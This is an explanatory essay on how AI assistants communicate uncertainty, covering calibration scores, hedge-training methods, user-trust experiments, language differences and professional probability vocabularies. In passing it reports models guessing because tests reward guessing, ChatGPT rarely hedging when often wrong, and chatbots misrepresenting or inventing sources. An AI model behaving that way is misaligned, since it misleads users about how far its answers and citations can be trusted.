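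A newer model can also abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic report, defines net score as correct answers minus incorrect ones. A hypothetical model that gets 600 answers right and 200 wrong has a net score of 400. A successor that gets 620 right and 230 wrong scores 390, because it adds more wrong answers than right ones. Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1 on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

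A model that judges facts well may still misjudge other kinds of claim. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. The report calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. The report uses "calibrated" loosely, since the criticism concerns the model's judgment rather than stated probabilities.

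Abstention scores are useful, but they distinguish only between answering and not answering. A patient who reads that a drug is "probably" safe with alcohol needs to know how often answers worded this way are right. A model could have a very low hallucination rate and still use "probably" both for answers that are right 60% of the time and for answers that are right 99% of the time.

### Why models sound surer than they should

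One cause is the way developers grade models. On a test that counts only correct answers, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthplace gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, explains that such incentives in training and testing make hallucinations worse. Developers who choose model versions by test score will tend to keep the ones that guess.

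A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The same formula gave the threshold for a criminal conviction. Anthropic's net score sets *k* at 1, so the threshold is 50%. To discourage answers that are less than 90% likely to be right, a test would have to deduct nine points for each mistake.

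Some widely followed tests now penalize wrong answers. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. If both were measured as shares of all questions, this would be like deducting half a point per mistake, and guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one in three.

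A model learns from these penalties when to answer, but they don't reward it for distinguishing an answer it is 60% sure of from one it is 95% sure of. The Brier score would, but the model would have to state a probability.

People's preferences are another cause. Developers commonly have raters compare pairs of answers, then train the model to write more like the ones the raters prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined such data and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. This finding helps explain why earlier models sounded so sure, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in models trained since.

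Models also learn hedges by imitating human writing. A doctor who writes "possibly" may be unsure or merely tactful, but either way the word reflects the doctor's state of mind. A model that learns to use "possibly" in similar sentences has learned where people hedge, which may not be where its own answers are unstable.

### Training a model on its own disagreements

If a model's answers already show how stable they are, developers can use them to teach it where to hedge. Eikema and colleagues did this in five steps:

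1. They put 5,654 trivia questions to a model, ten times each.
2. For each answer, they estimated internal confidence from how many of the model's other answers contradicted it.
3. They chose a hedge to match, using a table based on how people understand the words. "Likely", for example, stood for 55–70% and "certain" for more than 90%.
4. They had another model rewrite the answer to include the hedge.
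5. They trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the hedges depend only on whether the model's own answers agree with each other. Once trained, the model adds a hedge without answering the question ten times. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training then took about two and a half hours per model on a single chip.

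The table shows the faithfulness scores on trivia questions kept out of the training.

| Model | Before training | Before training, asked to express doubt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest of the three, OLMo 2 13B, did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. The method also worked with a different list of hedges. A version that estimated a number instead of choosing a word scored 0.81, so words seem about as easy for a model to learn as numbers.

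Training lowered OLMo 2 13B's share of correct answers by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points on the three question sets. The fall was as much as 6.6 points when compared with the untrained model asked to express doubt. Some of that larger gap may be due to the scoring method, which counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it and so favoured long answers that mention several names.

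Faithful answers can still be strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". The user asked for a name and got one marked as probably wrong. On the main set of trivia questions, the model called more than half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". Those answers were very unstable, so the hedges scored well, but "I don't know" would have been clearer. "Impossible" is also too strong for an answer with an internal confidence of up to 10%.

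Eikema and colleagues tested small models on short questions, nearly all of which called for a single fact. A long answer about a medical condition might contain twenty claims, each with a different internal confidence, and hedging every one could make it unreadable. The training also doesn't help with consistent errors. A model that always gives the same wrong dose would learn to present it as certain.

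Other methods use correct answers to address that problem. According to Eikema and colleagues, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write long answers with hedges that reflect how often its claims are right. This can reduce the model's confidence in errors it repeats, but it needs questions whose answers someone can check. Eikema and colleagues also point out that a model's hedges can match its error rate across a set of questions while misstating its own uncertainty about a particular answer.

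Duan and colleagues leave the model as it is and translate its hedges into percentages. Software could look up the value fitted to "very likely" for that model and show the user 36% instead of the phrase. Brier advised a similar adjustment for the rain forecasts described earlier. For GPT-4o on maths and medical questions, the average gap between the translated confidence and actual accuracy was 13 percentage points. A further standard correction, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, cut the gap to 3 points.

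Estimates can be uninformative even when the gap is small, as with Ben, the mechanic who gave every battery a 70% chance of failing. If a model uses much the same hedge for its best and worst answers, readers can't tell those answers apart by translating the hedge.

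## What do people do when an adviser or an AI assistant admits doubt?

A hedge is useful only if it leads the user to a better decision. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts nine in ten answers, whether right or wrong, accepts 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. If hedges make the user warier of every answer, the result is **lower trust**. The user might then accept half as many, 36 right and 9 wrong, and so lose 36 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones. If the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers, the result is **better-placed trust**, and the user might accept 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

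To tell a healthy loss of trust from a harmful one, researchers have to compare how people treat right and wrong answers. Many studies can't make this distinction because they measure only how much people say they trust the adviser.

### Doubt from officials and human advisers

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Readers saw short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, and some of the texts expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. Numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, while verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it somewhat more. People's existing beliefs affected whether they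 trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. Adding a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source. A small loss of trust in the number may be the right response, since readers should rely less on a figure they know is rough.

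These averages don't show that people disagreed somewhat in their reactions. In older studies of environmental risks that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty or competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In focus groups about breast screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while the better-educated groups generally thought patients should see the interval.

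People also seem to distinguish between uncertain advice and an adviser who seems unsure. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range, stated a probability or said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When participants chose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

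A mechanic might therefore do better to say "there's a 70% chance it's the battery" than "I'm not sure, but I think it's the battery". Similarly, the parents trusted a doctor less for saying outright that the diagnosis was unclear.

A range may even make advice more persuasive. In all but one of a set of later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more inclined to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it included a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always significant. This greater trust isn't necessarily better placed, because an adviser can also put a range around a bad forecast.

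### "I'm not sure, but…"

Sounding unsure may harm a human adviser's reputation, but it could help people who trust an AI assistant too much. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

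The improvement in accuracy matters more than the drop in agreement, because it means the hedges led to better decisions overall. They may not do so everywhere, since making people generally warier of a system can raise accuracy when the system is often wrong but lower it when the system is nearly always right.

First-person wording also seems to matter when people express certainty. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) found that people give less credence to certainty expressed in the first person. "I" may make a claim sound like one speaker's opinion, which would weaken a confident statement and make a doubtful one sound more doubtful.

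Small changes in wording can also make a large difference to how often people would rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues measured this by varying the answer's opening phrase.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
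| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The share of people who relied on an answer differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", a gap few writers would expect. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact gap is uncertain. But hardly anyone relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If an assistant put those words before an answer with a 70% chance of being right, most users would ignore the answer.

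### Longer answers seem more reliable

Users judge an assistant's answers by more than the doubt it expresses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions.

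They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people had given the right one a higher probability about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations.

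In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the stated confidence. People's estimates rose with the stated confidence, but also with the length of the explanation. The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

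The researchers then simulated an assistant whose hedges matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two happened to match, such as a "not sure" answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. However, nobody had used such an assistant.

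The model's admissions of doubt didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions any more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overrode the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who can't look up the right one or ask anybody else.

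Explanations can help when a reader is able to check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested this on two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. They could change their own answer after each. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation barely changed their accuracy, which was then 49%, but raised their confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

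In the second, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test with the help of an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5% right. The group with explanations accepted more of the system's right answers (89% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Perhaps a flaw in a written argument is easier to spot than a flaw in the description of a pattern. On both tasks, showing a probability for each possible answer was not significantly better than showing the answer alone. Each group in the logic test had only 20 people, so the results need repeating.

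People can find wrong answers more convincing than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that participants who saw no explanations or sources agreed with 78% of an assistant's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so this result probably isn't typical. Still, it shows a risk with common misconceptions, where a wrong answer may match what the user already believes.

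### What "85% confident" means to users

A percentage avoids the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", but users disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began by interviewing eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They showed them designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a drug's side effects and marked its answers with, for example, "85%" or "30%" confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the figure in several ways:

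- the probability that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- the share that came from the source it cited
- a sign that the chatbot had already checked the answer

Several people switched between these meanings within a single interview. As with a 30% chance of rain, it was unclear what the percentage referred to, even though the number itself was clear. The last meaning is the most dangerous because it can discourage people from checking. One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had verified the answer and that she didn't need to. Someone who takes 85% as a probability will instead expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong and may check the important ones.

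Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. Others found a percentage vague unless the chatbot explained where it came from. Many also wanted sources, but one admitted she might not open them if she was in a hurry.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Most thought it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health (79%) or the law (77%), compared with 42% for games and entertainment. About 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes, usually by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

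Finally, 5,151 people took part in an experiment. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. One gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day when the correct dose was 100 mg. The screenshot showed either no indicator or one of five kinds:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label
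- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The researchers showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the indicators didn't help people tell which answers were right. The experiment could therefore show whether people respond to an indicator, but not whether an accurate one would help them judge when to trust an answer.

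People rated answers slightly more accurate when they saw high confidence than when they saw low confidence, averaging 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. Initial trust was a little higher with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages, but the indicators often did no better than showing nothing. People trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw.

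Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, while the kind of indicator had no significant effect. Indicators may still be useful, since they are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right.

Average trust still fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues found that confident errors damaged trust most, and suggested that developers may do better to err on the side of caution. But an assistant that understates its confidence will lead some users to reject right answers. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because participants only rated a screenshot and made no decisions.

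### Which hedges help people spot mistakes

Some ways of showing doubt make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer had this effect.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both effects in a puzzle. One player sees a target pattern and tells an AI partner which pieces to place, but only the partner can see the 24 pieces. If the player asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, the partner may place the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of GPT-4.1 playing the partner and asked whether they would accept each move. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

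The last column of the table applies the acceptance rates to 100 moves, 36 of them right. It shows how many of those moves people would judge correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct judgments per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
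| Description, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a lot, because they could compare it with the instruction. Hedges on known errors helped further, and people who saw them did about as well as those who could see the board.

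The researchers had placed those hedges themselves, on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. A real assistant doesn't have the correct moves to check against, so for another group, Poelitz and colleagues added the same hedge whenever GPT-4.1's own estimates were spread across many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. But 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often.

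Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered trust without helping people judge which moves to trust. By the same calculation, people would accept 54 moves out of 100, instead of the 65 they accepted with descriptions alone, and would judge slightly fewer moves correctly. When a right move carried one of these hedges, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges "can do more harm than good". They were clearly worse than hedges on known errors, but the differences from descriptions alone weren't statistically significant, so it would be safer to say that they didn't help. Participants also judged recordings rather than playing the game, so they couldn't ask the model which piece it meant.

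The result depends on how well a model can detect its own mistakes. In GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the same signal only weakly separated right moves from wrong ones, scoring between 0.55 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5.

### Differences between languages

Most of these experiments used English, and a translated hedge may not have the same effect. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and tested them in both that language and English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Since they couldn't see the rest of the answer, the experiment measured how much they trusted the wording, not whether that trust was well placed.

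People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They were also more willing to rely on answers with weaker wording, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a reader may take "I think" as ordinary phrasing rather than a warning.

These patterns also appear in models' output. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o mark its confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, compared with about 4% of its English ones. A Japanese user would therefore see more doubt but react less to each instance.

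To calculate the probability that a user would rely on a wrong answer, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Probability of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
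| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

These figures cover only strongly worded answers, so they don't show how many errors a user would accept overall. Newer models may make fewer confident mistakes than GPT-4o, but the differences in how people read hedges will probably last longer.

Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain "The answer is…" even more than on a strongly worded answer, so leaving out expressions of confidence doesn't solve the problem.

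### When users stop saying "I don't know"

An assistant that expresses no doubt can also make its users less willing to admit their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

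In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the model and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, where no money was at stake, access to the model raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100. Across the experiments without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had access to the model. Besides filling gaps in their knowledge, some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

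Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically. Even with money at stake, people who saw it declined only 7% of the questions and got 14% right, so they would have lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions. People who didn't see it declined 39%, got 27% right and would have lost about 4 cents.

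Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied how accurate an AI system was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, a pattern Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated it.

The advice in the film experiments was almost always wrong, so people who followed it clearly trusted it too much. With an assistant that is usually right, it could be reasonable for people to answer more questions and feel more confident. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. The researchers also didn't vary how sure the advice sounded, so it's unclear whether a hedge from the model would have made people more willing to say "I don't know".

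## Which professional practices suit an assistant that advises non-experts?

An assistant can most safely borrow practices that don't require it to know how reliable it is. For example, it can state which event a percentage refers to, which group of people the percentage covers, and what would change the answer. Practices that require the assistant to rate its own judgment, such as putting a percentage on a hunch, work only as well as it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

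### An adviser in every field

Weather forecasters get daily feedback on one kind of prediction, while an assistant may answer questions about rain, a rash and a tenancy agreement in turn and rarely learns the outcome. A doctor can examine the patient and read the notes, but an assistant has only what the user types and whatever the software has stored from earlier conversations. It also has to judge its own reliability as it answers, without a manager or colleague to review the draft.

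An assistant has some advantages over a profession in communicating uncertainty. Users can ask it follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a medicine leaflet, and developers can test it on thousands of questions before release.

Professions can define the same word differently, which is a problem for an assistant that works in every field. The table shows what four ordinary words mean on the scales described earlier, with a dash where a scale doesn't define the word. The last row gives lay people's average estimates.

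| Who uses the word | "Remote" | "Probable" | "Common" | "Rare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence analysts | 1–5% | 55–80% | – | – |
| UK intelligence analysts | Up to about 5% | About 55–75% | – | – |
| Aircraft engineers (per flight hour) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| EU medicine leaflets | – | – | 1% to under 10% | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| US lawyers writing to auditors about a loss | Opponent's chance of winning is slight | Client's chance of winning is slight | – | – |
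| Radiologists (one proposed scale) | – | About 75% | – | – |
| Lay people | – | 71% | 59% | 10% |

A 3% risk is a "remote chance" to a British intelligence analyst and a "common" side effect on a medicine leaflet. A "probable" invasion is more likely than not, but a "probable" aircraft fault may occur once in 10,000 flight hours. An assistant that adopted one profession's definitions would mislead people in the other fields. If it changed definitions to suit the subject, users could not tell that the meaning of a word had changed.

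### What developers and researchers ask for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models were supposed to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. They were also supposed to use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked for them.

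The examples in that version penalised false precision and needless doubt. A model asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age could answer "100–150", but "127" broke the rules. In another example, a model gave the correct hash (a string of characters that software computes from a word) but began with "If I remember correctly". This was a "minor issue" because the hedge cast doubt on a right answer. OpenAI reserved "I think" for a guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", a phrase that people would surely interpret in different ways.

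OpenAI replaced those rules on 29 October 2026 and announced the new ones in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision has five core values and drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the new rules, models should be truthful about their uncertainty, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and follow relevant professional norms. The last requirement is hard to apply to a word like "probable" because professions have different norms for it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

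Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a constitution for its Claude models published in January. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes one of its aims, which is for Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". According to an online summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. The summary also lists avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble. In the preface to the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

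*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models follow human norms for expressing doubt and adapt to each user. It describes a *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Ulmer and colleagues explain why such errors are hard to catch. People normally judge a claim by how reliable its source seems and how plausible the claim is, but users who ask a chatbot about something they don't know can't easily judge whether the answer is plausible.

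An assistant shouldn't copy the human habit, noted by Ulmer and colleagues, of hedging more when talking to someone of higher status, such as a manager. When an assistant writes "perhaps", the user needs it to mean that the answer is doubtful. Assistants should borrow the practices that help listeners judge how far to rely on a claim and leave out those that smooth a relationship.

### Naming the event and the people

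An assistant can avoid the confusion over "a 30% chance of rain" by stating which event and which people a figure refers to, as in "About 3 in 100 people who take this tablet for a year get headaches because of it." This requires clear writing and a sound source, but the assistant doesn't need to know how reliable it is. The UK government similarly tells intelligence analysts to avoid wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen" because it implies a judgment without stating one.

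Choosing the right group is difficult because every person belongs to many. A 70-year-old smoker with asthma could look up the risk for all adults, for smokers and for people over 65, and get three different figures. Perhaps nobody has studied older smokers with asthma. Naming the group lets the user notice when a figure comes from people unlike her, though it doesn't settle which figure is right.

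Natural frequencies, such as "3 in 100 people", also require actual counts. Drug trials usually provide them, but there may be none for a tenant who asks whether her landlord will return her deposit. A model could easily tell her that "7 in 10 tenants like you get it back", which would look like a survey result. An assistant should use this format only for counts it can trace to a source. It should also do any arithmetic itself, because most people get problems about screening tests wrong even when the numbers are given as frequencies.

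### What would change the answer

Doctors' practice of safety-netting, or warning patients what to watch for, suits an assistant particularly well because the warning can help even when the answer is wrong in a way the model can't detect.

The user often has the facts that would settle the question, such as when a rash appeared or what a contract says. Similarly, the UK Attorney General's Office notes that government officials may know better than their lawyers who is likely to bring a legal challenge, and it expects the lawyers to reassess a risk as new facts emerge. An assistant can ask for the missing fact or explain how the answer depends on it.

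A doctor who tells a patient when to seek further help (safety-netting) has usually examined them and can offer another appointment, while an assistant can do neither. The assistant may compensate with a long list of alarming symptoms, which could frighten some users and lead others to skip the list. One or two warning signs are enough if the assistant says what to do about each and how soon. The same approach works outside medicine, as in "If you get a letter with a court date on it, see a lawyer before that date."

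### Numbers beside words

Putting a number beside each probability word would solve the problem in the vocabulary table, since "probable (about 70%)" means much the same in every field. This has worked better in intelligence reports than in medicine leaflets, where a word such as "common" can still raise people's estimates even with a number beside it. An assistant that has a good figure for how likely a side effect is should therefore give the figure without the word.

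A number an assistant gives may be a count, such as the share of people in a trial who had a side effect, which the assistant can quote as a doctor would. Or it may be the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Nobody should rely on that estimate until someone has compared the same model's estimates with the correct answers to similar questions. OpenAI's 2025 rule against percentages covered only the model's own uncertainty, so a model could follow it and still quote a percentage from a trial.

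Ulmer and colleagues share the professions' worry about false precision, especially when the number comes from a machine. Rounding is a partial remedy, because their review reports that people tend to treat multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as exact, so "about 70%" sounds like an estimate and "68%" like a measurement. An assistant with only a rough idea can round the figure or give a range, and one with no tested basis for a figure should use words.

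### Reasons instead of confidence ratings

An assistant should keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as intelligence analysts do. But the confidence labels "high", "moderate" and "low" have worked poorly even among analysts, and chatbot users disagree about what a confidence rating measures. A rating would also be another of the model's estimates of its own reliability.

An assistant can instead say why it is or isn't confident, with phrases like "I found two large trials", "I haven't looked this up" or "I don't know how old you are." OpenAI's 2025 rules included some phrases of this kind, such as "If my information is up to date." One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a confidence indicator would show "how much research I should put in myself". A reason helps more with that decision than a rating does, because it shows the user what to check.

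Models can also be wrong about what their answers are based on. Warren and colleagues cite research in which chatbots misrepresented or invented their sources. The software that runs an assistant can reduce this problem by recording which pages the model opened and showing the user that list. When a model cites a trial from memory, there is no such record, so the user should look the trial up before relying on it for anything important.

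### Leaving the decision to the user

Forensic scientists can leave the conclusion to a judge or jury because the court has the rest of the evidence. A person who asks an assistant about a lump may have heard from no other expert, and very few of the mock jurors who heard a likelihood ratio updated their beliefs correctly. If an assistant offered only "moderate support for a cyst", the person would have to turn that into a conclusion, which is hard to do without training. The assistant should say how likely a cyst is and what it has assumed.

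An assistant should let users make any choice that depends on what they want. Suppose someone with a bad knee is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy. The assistant can give the chance of recovery with each, but it can't know whether this person would rather avoid an operation or get back to work sooner.

People who ask for advice may find such an answer evasive. The assistant can go further with a conditional recommendation, such as "If you mainly want to avoid surgery, physiotherapy looks better." The Attorney General's Office similarly wants government lawyers to give ministers their full and frank view of the arguments on both sides, while recognising that the minister decides.

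### Being cautious when mistakes are costly

An assistant needs something like an engineer's safety margin, but it first has to decide whether to answer at all.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranked the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much worse each result is than the one before it, which depends on the question. The scores below are invented.

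| Result | Everyday question | Dangerous question |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −10 |

A hedged answer to an everyday question scores 0.7*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the model's chance of being right. A hedged answer is better than no answer when *p* is above 42%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one when *p* is above 83%. On the dangerous question, these thresholds rise to 78% and 96%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore give a hedged answer to a question about a film, but no answer to a question about the dose of a drug.

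An assistant should express caution in its recommendation and leave the probability unchanged. If the evidence gives a 95% chance that a mushroom is edible, the assistant should say so and still advise against eating it, because a mistake could kill someone. If it lowered the figure to 60% to discourage the user, the figure would be false. A user who then added her own caution would double-count the danger, as a client, architect and engineer do when they each add a safety margin to the same walkway.

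Too much caution also does harm, as Anthropic's constitution recognises. Someone who goes to hospital after every warning loses time and money, and may later ignore a warning that matters. The assistant often can't know how large these losses would be, so it should give its best estimate and explain why its advice is more cautious: "It's probably harmless, but I'd get it checked today because the alternative is serious." A user who has already had a nurse check it can then disregard the advice.

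### Publishing accuracy records

The US weather service publishes scores for its rain forecasts. A similar record for an assistant might show that its medical answers containing "probably" were right 75% of the time. Developers could measure this by asking the assistant questions whose answers they know.

OpenAI already publishes a different kind of result. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well models followed the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its requirements. Another model graded the responses. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters.

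High compliance also doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. A grader may approve of "I think" in a doubtful answer without checking how often the model's "I think" answers are right.

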